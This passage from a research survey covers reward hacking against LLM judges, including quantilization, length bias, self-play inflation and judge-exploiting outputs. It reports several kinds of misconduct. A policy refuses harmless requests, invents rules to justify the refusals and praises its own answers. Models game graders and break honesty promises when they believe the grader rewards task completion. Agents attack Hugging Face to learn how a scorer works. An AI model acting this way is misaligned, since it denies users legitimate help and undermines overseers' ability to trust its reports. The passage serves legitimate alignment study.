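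*Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computer interfaces, describes a system that trains its reward model on the current policy's attempts. The survey still lists the robustness of judges under sustained optimization as an open problem.

### Quantilization

A developer can limit how strongly answers are selected for high scores, instead of running new checks on the judge as the policy's answers change. Demski and Garrabrant observe that typical outputs avoid the extremal effect and that optimizing too hard produces outputs outside the typical range. Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a 2016 paper, limits selection by ranking the policy's possible answers by score and picking one at random from the top share q. With q at 10%, for example, the editor could sample 100 drafts and print a random one of the ten with the highest scores.

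The rule guarantees that, whatever errors the judge makes, no answer becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the original policy. If ordinary answers do an average harm of c, and no answer does negative harm, the average harm after quantilization is at most c/q. For example, if one ordinary draft in 1,000 is plagiarized and q = 10%, at most one printed essay in 100 is plagiarized, even if the judge gives plagiarized drafts the highest scores.

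Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, because any rule that picks one of n samples makes no answer more than n times as likely. But quantilization can reach the same average score percentile with a lower limit. The winner of best-of-64 has an average score percentile of 64/65, or 98.5%. Quantilization matches this with q = 2/65, which makes no answer more than 32.5 times as likely. If the judge is badly wrong about the top 0.1% of scores, best-of-64 picks an answer from that region 6.2% of the time, and quantilization does so 3.1 to 3.3% of the time.

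An example from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows how much quantilization depends on q. A policy has five possible outputs. From the lowest score to the highest, their probabilities are 50%, 30%, 16%, 3.5% and 0.5%, and their true values are 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. Best-of-n reaches an average value of 0.68 at n = 8, then declines toward 0.10 as it increasingly picks the rarest output, which has the highest score. Quantilization with q = 20% gives 0.79, because the best output makes up most of the top fifth. With q = 0.5%, it always picks the rarest output and gives 0.10. Choosing q therefore still requires the developer to know roughly where the scores stop being reliable, and finding that out requires graded answers, as does tuning the number of samples.

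Quantilization offers little protection against common errors. When 67% of a policy's answers are wrong, as with the 0.5B policy on GSM8K, dividing by q gives a limit above 100%, which doesn't restrict the error rate. The guarantee also weakens if a developer repeatedly trains the policy on the selected answers. If the policy learns to reproduce each selection exactly, four rounds with q = 10% can make an answer up to 10,000 times as likely as it was at the start.

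## Causal effects: features that accompany quality without producing it

A policy trained on selected answers learns whatever those answers have in common, which may be only the signs of good work. Good essays tend to be fluent and thorough, so a judge that can't check an argument directly can still score essays fairly well from these signs. Training against the judge makes the signs more common, but whether the essays also improve depends on what produced the signs.

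### Length as a worked case

Suppose the editor's drafts have an average length of 300 words and an average quality of 6. Informativeness I makes a draft better and also longer, because information takes space. Wordiness W only makes it longer. If I and W are independent standard normal variables, quality V and length L might be

V = 6 + I and L = 300 + 50(I + W)

A hypothetical judge scores drafts by length alone, and its scores correlate with quality at 0.71, which looks respectable. If the editor picks a 400-word draft, 100 words longer than average, its expected quality is 7, because on average half of the extra words come from information. If the editor instead tells the policy to write 100 more words and it only becomes wordier, an average draft reaches 400 words but its quality stays at 6.

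The instruction may also make the judge's ranking less accurate. If the policy adds 100 words of padding to every draft, the longest drafts are still the most informative on average, and only the level of the scores is wrong. But if the policy makes every draft 400 words long, the judge can no longer use length to tell better drafts from worse ones. Padding also lowers quality if it bores the reader.

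The correlation of 0.71 doesn't distinguish between these cases. According to the conference talk *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a stand-in measure stays useful as long as improvements in it match improvements in the target, and this matters more than the correlation. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi distinguish three causal structures, including the hidden common cause in this example. They argue that a system that learns on such a structure without accounting for it can end up optimizing a measure that departs from the true goal.

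Gao and colleagues use length as an example of both the causal and extremal effects. In the causal case, informativeness makes answers both longer and better, and length contributes nothing. The editor could find out which effect applies by having the policy lengthen some ordinary drafts, then grading both versions by hand. If the longer versions are no better, the problem is causal.

### Choosing long drafts and learning to write them

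Best-of-n only selects among existing drafts, so it can't produce a causal effect as Manheim and Garrabrant define it, but it can produce the same padded essay as an instruction to write more. Suppose some topics offer more to say than others, but all drafts on one topic are equally informative. Length still correlates with quality at 0.71 across topics, but differences in length between drafts on the same topic reflect only wordiness, so best-of-n picks the wordiest draft.

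Manheim and Garrabrant call this an ignored shared cause. Score and quality are uncorrelated when the shared cause is held fixed. Manheim and Garrabrant compare the result to an extremal effect because the situation differs from the one in which the correlation arose. The reader gets a longer essay that is no better, even though nobody lengthened any of the drafts.

Many training methods combine selection and intervention. For example, a developer may use a judge to select answers and then train the policy on them, which also changes the policy's answers to other prompts.

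### Self-play on school mathematics

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied such a combination. In each of two rounds, Qwen3-4B answered 128 GSM8K problems four times each and judged its own answers without seeing the correct answer. It then trained on pairs of an accepted and a rejected answer to the same problem. The training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one. To keep accuracy low, Zhou turned off extended reasoning and asked only for a final answer and a short trace of the working.

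Accuracy was measured by comparing each final answer with the dataset's solution, a check that neither the judge nor the training process had access to. On the 1,319 test problems, the judge accepted 71.6% of answers before training and 93.8% afterwards, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The false-positive rate rose from 65% to 91%. In longer runs of five rounds, acceptance stayed near 90% and accuracy about flat.

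In a control run, the answer key replaced the judge's verdict and the rest of the training stayed the same. Accuracy rose by 3 percentage points, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy changed by less than one point. The inflation therefore came from rewarding the judge's verdicts, not from DPO itself.

Let a be accuracy, f the false-positive rate and m the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. The gap between acceptance and accuracy is then

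(1 − a)f − am ≤ 1 − a

Zhou calls this bound falsifiable, but it follows from the fact that a judge can't accept more than 100% of answers, so no experiment could violate it. The experiments do show how close the gap comes to the bound:

| Policy and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
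| 8B, GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
| 4B, harder variants of GSM8K, with reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| 4B, TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

The starting false-positive rate matters too. Llama-3.1-8B, which at first accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers, showed a weaker effect. Zhou ranks settings by the initial value of f(1 − a), the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted. Lyu and colleagues use a similar product to predict which individual error a policy will exploit first.

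The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were shorter on average than those it had accepted before. They were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic errors. In a replication with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, acceptance rose clearly in three of five runs, and in those runs the answers became longer. The share that hit the token limit rose from 14% to between 40% and 44%. A length penalty might therefore have helped with Gemma, but not with Qwen. Zhou calls the quality that the judge rewards "plausibility" but does not identify the features that produce it.

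These features also influence other judges. Zhou had five judges score the 4B policy's answers from before and after training, with these results from one run:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Acceptance rate for correct answers minus rate for wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, used in training | 65% → 91% | 31 → 6 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% | 27 → 8 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% | 21 → 5 points |
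| Qwen3-8B | 59% → 83% | 36 → 10 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 38 → 17 points |
| Panel of the first three, all must accept | 44% → 55% | 31 → 9 points |

The Llama and Gemma judges also accepted more of the policy's errors, so the policy had not only learned quirks of Qwen3-4B. The panel's 55% acceptance rate is weaker evidence, because three judges with the same individual rates but unrelated errors would still all accept 47% of the wrong answers. Most of the panel's failure therefore comes from how lenient its members are. Using the panel as the reward didn't solve the problem either. The share of the policy's wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73% after this training, and the share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%.

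Zhou found a similar gap with selection alone. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judged them itself, and hidden tests checked whether they worked. The gap between acceptance and correctness rose from 20 percentage points for a single program to 59 for best-of-16, while the share of selected programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%.

In a separate check on single programs for the same problems, the judge accepted about 88% of the working programs and 45% of the broken ones, so it had some ability to tell them apart. Selection may have gained so little because of an ignored shared cause, the difficulty of the problem. Easy problems lead to programs that work and also to programs that look right, which raises the judge's agreement with the tests across problems but not among programs for the same problem. Alternatively, the policy may have solved most problems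 either always or never, in which case even a perfect judge could have improved the results only slightly.

The wording of the judge's instructions also had a large effect on how many programs it accepted. With a strict prompt, Llama-3.1-8B's acceptance rate for best-of-16 programs was 11 percentage points below the share that worked. With a lenient prompt, its acceptance rate for the same programs was 72 points above that share.

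### Committing to an answer first

Telling the judge, Qwen3-4B, to solve each problem itself before scoring did not help much, and it still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own final answer before comparing the two, and accepted the policy's answer only if they matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the policy's answer throughout. Hiding that answer until the judge had solved the problem gave about the same rate on the full test set, and the judge still accepted 97% of correct answers.

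In ordinary judging, a solution's tidiness can affect the verdict directly. Under the new rule, only agreement between the two final answers counts, so presentation has no effect unless it changes the judge's answer. A wrong answer passes only when the judge makes the same mistake, so if the judge's answer is independent of the policy's, the false-positive rate can't exceed the judge's own error rate on those problems, which was about 7%. The measured rate was lower because there are many ways to get a problem wrong.

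Zhou concludes that the policy's answer had been anchoring the judge, but the opportunity to calculate may also have mattered. The ordinary judge's reply was limited to 256 tokens, and the prompt listed the score before the explanation. If the judge followed that order, it scored the answer before writing any calculations. In the Gemma replication, the judge that solved the problems had 2,048 tokens and reasoning switched on. Giving the ordinary judge as much room to reason, without making it commit to an answer, would separate the two explanations.

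The rule also worked as a training reward. In three runs, the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer and accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The policy's accuracy stayed about flat, so preventing the inflation did not make it better at mathematics.

The method needs a judge that can solve the task. On the coding problems, committing first changed the gap for best-of-16 as follows:

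| Judge | Ordinary scoring | Committing first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59 points | 64 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 38 points | 23 points |

The smallest judge's own solutions were mostly wrong, so comparing programs with them made its results worse. Qwen3-14B ended with a gap of 23 points, the same as the 8B model.

GSM8K was an unusually favourable case. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems as a judge but only 21% as a policy with its reasoning suppressed, so the judge could produce something close to an answer key. When a policy already reasons as well as it can, a judge of the same ability has no such advantage. The answers must also be easy to match, and a good essay may differ from the one the judge would have written. For open-ended work, Zhou suggests committing to a rubric or a set of executable tests, but leaves this to future research.

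### What a policy carries over to new questions

The self-play errors appeared on test problems that the policy had never trained on, so the policy must have learned something general. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, investigated which of a judge's errors spread in this way. In 814 reinforcement learning runs, they trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering had the higher expected reward only if the chance of acceptance was above one half. Each run used 750 training questions and about as many new test questions. The graders included the answer key, five open models of similar size to the policies, the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, and artificial graders with errors the researchers had placed by hand.

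When a grader's errors were specific to single answers, the policy did not learn to exploit them on new questions. One artificial grader accepted a fixed 35% of all possible wrong answers, chosen by a hash function, so its choices were repeatable but had no pattern a model could learn. The policy memorized which wrong answers to the training questions this grader accepted, and by the end of training 83% to 85% of its wrong answers to them passed. On new questions, the grader accepted only 35% to 36% of the policy's wrong answers, as expected by chance.

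Correct knowledge didn't generalize to new questions much better. The graders that had the answers corrected only about one more answer per hundred new questions than a grader with no outside knowledge. Policies trained with the answer key also chose which new questions to answer no better than a simple rule, which had the untrained model answer each question 32 times and abstain where its answers agreed least.

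Preferences about the form of an answer did spread. A grader that accepted most wrong answers of at least five words made answers to new questions longer in all eight runs. In another case, Llama trained with an OLMo judge began to answer in full sentences, and its answers became about twice as long. When it answered questions it had previously got wrong, about a third of its answers were now right, compared with 12% after training with the answer key. Yue and Vance read 14 of these answers and found that most were real corrections, though a few had benefited from generous grading, so length can sometimes be a real sign of quality.

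They put the different errors on one scale by dividing each error's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions:

| What the grader's verdicts followed | Share of the effect that carried over |
|---|---|
| A hash of the question and the answer | 0.01 |
| One judge's preference for particular wrong answers | 0.09 |
| Wrong answers that all the judges accept | 0.26 |
| The length of the answer | 0.67 |
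| The type of question | 0.77 to 0.87 |

### Twelve verdicts about former states

Doubts about a type of question had the most striking consequences. At their default threshold, judges accepted so many wrong answers that the policies hardly learned to abstain, so Yue and Vance made the judges stricter. At the strictest setting, a judge accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers. For the Qwen3.5-9B judge, this meant rejecting any answer unless it put the probability of correctness above 0.98. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a probability of 0.96.

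The training set contained 17 questions about capitals of former states. Llama knew 12 of the answers, and the judge rejected 11 of those. On a separate test, the trained policy refused to name 98% of the 187 former-state capitals it had known before training, but only 1% of present-day capitals. It had not forgotten the former-state capitals, because it answered 94% of the refused questions correctly when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know".

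To test whether the twelve answers were responsible, they built a grader that copied the rejections of another judge, Mistral-Nemo, and changed only its verdicts on those twelve. The table shows the share of known former-state capitals that the policies refused afterwards, averaged over two runs each:

| Of the twelve correct answers, rejected | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 31% | 85% | 91% | 97% |
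| Qwen | 15% | 41% | 81% | 76% |

The result was even clearer with a more lenient grader, which accepted about as many answers as the answer key. Llama refused 5% of the capitals when this grader accepted all twelve answers and 90% when it rejected them, with three runs each. Being a former state doesn't make an answer wrong, but the judges were less likely to accept answers to such questions, and the policies learned to refuse them generally.

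The policies' rule was also cruder than the judges' behaviour. The OLMo judge would have rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The policy trained with that judge refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day states.

Strictness explains part of the loss. Graders that rejected correct answers at random, and made the policies abstain equally often, removed about 50% of the former-state capitals for Llama and 19% for Qwen. The strictest judges removed 89% to 98% and 53% to 82%, respectively. But over all test questions, policies trained with judges withheld about as many answers they knew as policies trained with random rejections. Overall accuracy and abstention rates therefore don't reveal the lost category, so a developer has to count refusals by type of question. Before training, the developer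 can also measure how often the judge rejects answers that the policy gives consistently.

Yue and Vance avoided most of the loss by grading answers against the policy's own vote. Before training, the policy answered each question 32 times. If at least 20 answers agreed, that answer became the key. Otherwise, only "I don't know" was rewarded. Like committing first, this fixes an answer before grading starts. Across six combinations of policy and dataset, it scored on average only 0.2 points out of 100 below training with the real answer key. The policies refused 9% to 11% of the questions about former-state capitals. The method did worse where the policy was confidently wrong. For Qwen on trivia questions, it scored 3.4 points below training with the real key.

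All of this concerns short answers. A further experiment on refusing requests didn't settle whether such doubts spread the same way in longer responses, because the judges' rejections weren't concentrated in particular categories.

### Do causal effects behave like regressional ones?

Gao and colleagues regard the causal effect as a generalization of the regressional one. In both, something besides quality raises the score, so selecting for high scores partly selects for that other factor. The researchers expected causal effects in their experiments to look much like regressional ones.

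This is largely right for best-of-n. The judge scores every candidate, so selection favours any feature the judge overrates, whether length or a random quirk.

Training is different, because the policy has to answer new questions without seeing the judge's scores for them. The judge's fixed error about an answer, B, which comes back every time the judge scores that answer, can be divided into

B = S + U

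where S depends on features the policy can recognize, such as length or type of question, and U is specific to one answer. Best-of-n selects for both. Training carries S over to new questions but leaves U behind, as the 0.01 for the hash and the 0.77 to 0.87 for question types show.

The rise in false positives in Zhou's self-play would not by itself contradict the view of Gao and colleagues. Suppose all problems were equally hard, and the 4B policy had kept its original answers and only shifted probability toward the accepted ones until the judge accepted 93.8%. Its false-positive rate would then have been about 92%, close to the measured 91%. But its accuracy would have risen to about 26.5%, because the judge accepted correct answers more often than wrong ones. Measured accuracy stayed near 20%.

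This is only weak evidence for the causal explanation, since filtering gains less when difficulty varies, and even training on the answer key added only 3 points. The spread to new problems and other judges is better evidence, because random errors specific to one judge would produce neither.

Neither study shows that a non-causal feature lowers average quality by itself. Accuracy stayed flat in Zhou's main experiment. Overall reward fell under the strictest judges in Yue and Vance's experiments, but strict graders with random errors also made the policies withhold many correct answers. A causal effect could therefore look like a regressional one on a graph of average quality against score.

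Averaging over judges can't correct for features that they all reward or distrust. A majority vote of five judges still removed 85% of the known former-state capitals for Qwen and 95% for Llama.

### Training judges to ignore non-causal features

Another approach is to train the judge on examples in which the misleading feature no longer accompanies quality. So far, researchers have mostly tried this with reward models that have a numerical output head. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) shows the risk for an ordinary reward model. It trained a small one on data where agreeing with the user often accompanied being right. When that relationship changed, the model's worst-case accuracy was 47%, compared with 49% for random scores. In a similar test with a misleading concept in place of agreement, worst-case accuracy fell to 31%.

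In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) add two kinds of artificial pairs to the training data. To make the first kind, a language model lists attributes that should determine quality, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. Since the rewrite should leave everything else about the same, length or style can't easily explain the preference.

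The second kind puts two existing answers under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. For example, a long and a short essay about car-free city centres might appear under a question about vaccines. Neither answers it, so a reward model that still prefers the long essay is rewarding something other than relevance. For such a pair, the training loss is

−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

where Δ is the difference between the two scores. The loss is smallest when Δ is zero. An advantage of this design is that nobody has to list the misleading features in advance. However, a reward model could learn to give equal scores only when both answers are irrelevant, and continue to favour length when they are relevant.

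On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models prefer the better of two answers, the method raised the accuracy of a pairwise model based on Gemma-2-9B from 81.2% to 87.8%. RRM, an earlier augmentation method, reached 82.5%. Srivastava and colleagues also tested the models on answers with changes that should not affect quality, such as paraphrases or added irrelevant text. Their model was more accurate than the alternatives on 21 of 23 kinds of change. But its accuracy still fell by 19.8% from its level on the original answers, compared with 21.5% for RRM, so most of the sensitivity remained.

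They also tested the method under optimization. For 2,985 prompts, the new and the ordinary reward model each chose the best of n answers, and GPT-4 compared the two choices:

| n | New model's choice preferred | Ordinary model's choice preferred | Tie | New model's share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.1% | 13.9% | 58.1% | 67% |
| 8 | 34.3% | 17.2% | 48.4% | 67% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 20.5% | 39.5% | 66% |
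| 32 | 44.8% | 21.9% | 33.3% | 67% |

Srivastava and colleagues take the consistent gains as evidence of robustness to rare misleading features, which appear mostly when n is large. If so, one would expect the new model to win a larger share of the comparisons that don't end in a tie as n grows, but its share stays at about two thirds. Its lead in the raw percentages grows because ties become rarer. GPT-4 may also share some of the preferences that the method is meant to remove. That objection doesn't apply to their test on GSM8K, which has known answers. The new model also chose better there at every n.

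A judge may be sensitive to length even if its average reward is the same for short and long answers. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) groups answers to mathematics problems by length and finds that its model's average reward hardly differs between groups, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The dataset marked all of these answers as preferred, so a flat average may well be right there. It would be wrong for the editor's drafts, because longer drafts contain more information on average and deserve higher scores. A better test of whether a judge ignores length is to change the length of an answer while keeping its content fixed.

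Researchers can also look for the feature in the trained policy's outputs. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) does this for flattery. Its training data link the preferred answers with the phrase "Yes, you are right", and after reinforcement learning it counts how often the policies use the phrase. This count can show that a policy learned the habit, but not whether the habit does harm. For example, the full sentences that Llama learned from the OLMo judge would have counted as a length bias, even though they came with more correct answers.

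## Adversarial effects: outputs made to win the judge's approval

A policy may learn to write full sentences because a judge prefers them, and those sentences can still help a reader. Other material, such as a paragraph assuring the grader that the essay is excellent, serves only to influence the judge. The process that produced this material may have had no aims, even though the result looks like the work of an adversary.

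### What counts as an adversary

Manheim and Garrabrant call a Goodhart effect adversarial when it is caused by an agent whose goals differ from those of the person relying on the score. The agent can work through any of the other mechanisms. Gao and colleagues call the effect adversarial when a policy actively manipulates the proxy. An output that manipulates the judge without anyone intending it to can therefore count as adversarial under one definition but not the other.

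The clearest adversary is an outside party, such as the writer who wants a car-sharing company mentioned in print. The writer has that goal before the editor adopts any judge. Manheim and Garrabrant link this case to Campbell's law, which holds that the more decisions depend on a quantitative indicator, the more people will corrupt it.

A policy trained to raise the judge's score resembles a writer paid for high scores, as in the cobra effect. But reinforcement learning only makes high-scoring outputs more likely, so it can produce manipulative outputs whether or not the policy has anything we would call a goal.

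Some models also reason about how a grader will assess them and act accordingly. This requires an internal representation of the grader and a tendency to do what the grader seems to reward, which is much closer to having a goal.

Blind search can produce outputs that mislead the judge without any agent intending it. If one draft in a thousand happens to contain misleading text, best-of-n will eventually select it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a less blind case, in which an optimizer detected the judge's preference for certain terms and rewrote an agent's prompt so that every explanation began with boilerplate full of them. The optimizer broke no rules and used no tools. Scores rose even though the added text was meaningless.

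### How training settles on an exploit

Lyu and colleagues studied how an exploit can spread without any planning by the policy. They trained a 1.5B Qwen policy on mathematics problems, with judges that compared each answer with the correct one. The judges still accepted some non-answers, such as meaningless symbols or unsupported claims of correctness. One judge was 97.9% accurate on ordinary answers but accepted a particular non-answer on 63% of problems. The model that judge was derived from was less accurate, at 93.3%, though it accepted the same non-answer on only 13% of problems.

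Lyu's group predicted the first exploit by multiplying the share of the policy's answers that are a given non-answer by the rate at which the judge accepts it. Multiplying that product by the number of answers per training step gives the rewards the non-answer earns per step. If the policy writes 256 answers per step, 2% of them are the non-answer and the judge accepts 60% of those, the non-answer earns about three rewards per step. This calculation doesn't depend on the policy's knowledge or goals. In the main runs, no non-answer that started below 1.92 rewards per step took hold within 300 steps. The non-answers that took hold had first collected between 234 and 804 rewards, and the time they took was roughly inversely proportional to their starting rate.

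Lyu's group fine-tuned the policy to produce such non-answers occasionally before reinforcement learning began, so the experiment doesn't show how an exploit first appears. They added this step because the original policy produced non-answers only 19 times in 174,760 responses and the control runs that started without them showed no exploitation.

Difficulty also mattered. Policies exploited the judge in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of 12 on easy ones. GRPO's normalization offers an explanation. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers in a group, each accepted answer has an advantage of

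√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

Early in training, vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of responses to hard problems and 64% of responses to easy ones, so an accepted response had an advantage of about 1.9 on hard problems and 0.7 on easy ones. An accepted non-answer therefore changes the policy more when ordinary attempts rarely succeed. The hard and easy problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

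### An exploit that also worked on the reference judge

Yixin Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale found a more serious case without planting any exploits. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), they used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the reference judge. It scored answers to general user requests on a scale of 0 to 9, and they used about 164,000 of these scores to train Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some judges learned to give a score immediately. Others learned to reason first, by imitating the reference judge's written reasoning and then by reinforcement learning on its scores.

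Liu's group trained three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. They then had both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b score the policies' answers to 1,000 new requests.

The judges that did not reason produced ordinary overoptimization. Most policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge they trained with, while their reference scores rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14B judge didn't prevent it, and none of the four KL penalty strengths tested did either.

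With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the reference scores kept rising, slowly until about 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Anyone looking only at the two scores would have concluded that the reasoning judges had solved the problem.

The researchers then read the outputs of the Llama policy trained with the 4B judge. In more than 100 examples, the policy consistently refused harmless requests, invented rules that supposedly required the refusal, and added text that praised the response. The reference judge gave these answers high scores even though they were useless to the person asking.

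The same policy did well on Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compared its answers with those of a fixed baseline model. Liu's group also trained a Llama policy with an 8B reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs. The table shows win rates against the baseline, adjusted for style:

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with the pairwise judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
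| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with the 4B single-score judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4% | 8.2% |

The benchmark thus ranked a manipulative 8B model far above a 70B model from the same family, and the pairwise version above GPT-4.1. The pairwise policy attributed extra requirements to the user, which its own answer met and the competing answer did not. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as real. The policies trained from the two Qwen models did not do as well on this benchmark, which Liu's group attributes to differences between the base models.

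The judging prompt for the hard requests tells GPT-4.1 to write its own answer before comparing the other two. Zhou found that a similar instruction helped little in mathematics unless a fixed rule then compared the final answers. No such rule exists for open-ended requests, so a misleading passage can still influence the comparison.

### Agreement between judges can hide a shared error

Liu's group varied how they trained the judges. Agreement in the table is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance:

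| Training judge | Agreement with reference judge | Reference score of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | rises, then falls |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the reference judge | 0.90 | rises, then falls |
| 4B, reasoning learned without imitation | 0.85 | similar overoptimization |
| 4B, imitating the reference judge's reasoning | 0.86 | rises sharply late in training |
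| 8B, imitating brief reasoning (43 tokens on average) | 0.80 | more severe overoptimization |
| 8B, imitating medium reasoning (200 tokens) | 0.86 | better, but below the next row on average |
| 8B, imitating long reasoning (982 tokens) | 0.89 | rises sharply late in training |

A judge's agreement with the reference judge on ordinary answers did not predict the results of training with it. The 14B judge with rubrics had the highest agreement, yet its policies overoptimized. The two 4B judges differed by only 0.01 in agreement and had opposite results. An untuned Qwen3-4B that reasoned before scoring also produced little improvement, so reasoning alone was not enough.

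A simple model suggests why imitation mattered. Let V be true quality, G the reference judge's score and J the training judge's score, with

G = V + C and J = V + C + D

where C is an error that both judges make and D is the training judge's own error. Training against J can exploit either error. If D is easier to exploit, J rises faster than G, and a developer sees ordinary overoptimization. If the training judge closely copies the reference judge, D offers little to exploit and the policy turns to C. Both scores then rise even if V falls. The difference between the two scores is D, so it contains no information about C.

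On this reading, the small judges that imitated gpt-oss-120b's reasoning ended up with its weaknesses as well as its strengths. Liu and colleagues draw the more favourable conclusion that detailed supervision of a judge's reasoning makes the judge more effective. Their reference scores would rise under either explanation, so they can't distinguish between the two. GPT-4.1's verdicts show that C extends beyond one model's quirks, and Zhou also found errors that transfer between judges. But GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so a judge from another developer might have been less susceptible.

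Many experiments use a stronger judge as the reference measure. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), for example, tracks the gap between a training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, and the share of criteria that only the training judge marks as satisfied. The paper acknowledges that the stronger judge is not ground truth, but argues that a fixed bias in either judge can't create or remove a divergence during training. That is correct, but in Liu's experiment the shared error grew as the policy learned to exploit it, and a growing error can hide a failure that a fixed bias could not. Detecting such a failure would require an answer key or human grades.

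### Gao's expectation in 2022

Gao and colleagues thought their own models were too weak to use adversarial strategies. They warned that more capable models might depart from the trends they had measured, possibly abruptly.

Liu's results fit that warning. Gao's group found that, without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so its square root, d, grew roughly in proportion to steps. Their formula for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d), would predict a reference score that rises more and more slowly before it falls. But with Liu's reasoning judges, the reference score rose faster late in training.

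Size alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Gao's policies had 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, not far below Liu's 8 billion, and the larger overoptimized no more than the smaller. The type of judge may matter more. Gao's reward models scored a text directly, while Liu's reasoning judges wrote out an argument that a misleading passage could influence. Liu's policies had also gone through much more modern training before the experiment.

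It is also unclear whether Liu's policies were adversarial in the sense Gao's group meant. The policies answered without writing any reasoning first, and ordinary reinforcement could have spread a misleading style once it appeared. Their outputs manipulated the judge, but this does not show that the policies planned to do so.

According to *RLSR* (2025), policies quickly learned to deceive small judges with misleading formatting and calculations, but GPT-4o resisted exploitation under various prompts. The tasks involved formal reasoning, which a capable judge can check, so the result may not extend to essays or advice.

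### Models that reason about their graders

A policy that earns high scores and one that pursues them can behave identically during training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish the two policies by changing what a model believes about its grader. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents the grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

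They made two copies of a model and trained them on invented documents with opposite claims. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. The models were two versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in reinforcement learning that focused on capabilities, before any safety training:

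| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the belief grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In separate coding tests, the model also became more likely to follow the grader's supposed style preferences over those of users or developers. Its choices changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties, so training had not simply made it more responsive to everyone's preferences. Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests had a similar effect, raising the average shift in behaviour toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

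In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined what models write while reasoning. Over part of o3's capabilities training, the share of its responses on alignment tests that mentioned it might be in one rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it had not trained on such tests. It also reasoned more about grading and oversight in difficult engineering tasks. Successful cheating remained very rare during training, so a model can reason about a grader without deceiving it.

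These studies concern automated graders in general, many of which are fixed tests, so they suggest what a model could do with an LLM judge but don't measure it. A model's beliefs about its grader can also be wrong. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, and wrongly believed it would check how they had obtained their answers.

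Reward-seeking could make exploits harder to predict. Lyu's calculation uses how often the starting policy produces each exploit. A model that reasons about its grader might produce an exploit only when it believes a certain kind of grader is present, so the frequency measured under other conditions would be near zero.

### Training the judge on known exploits

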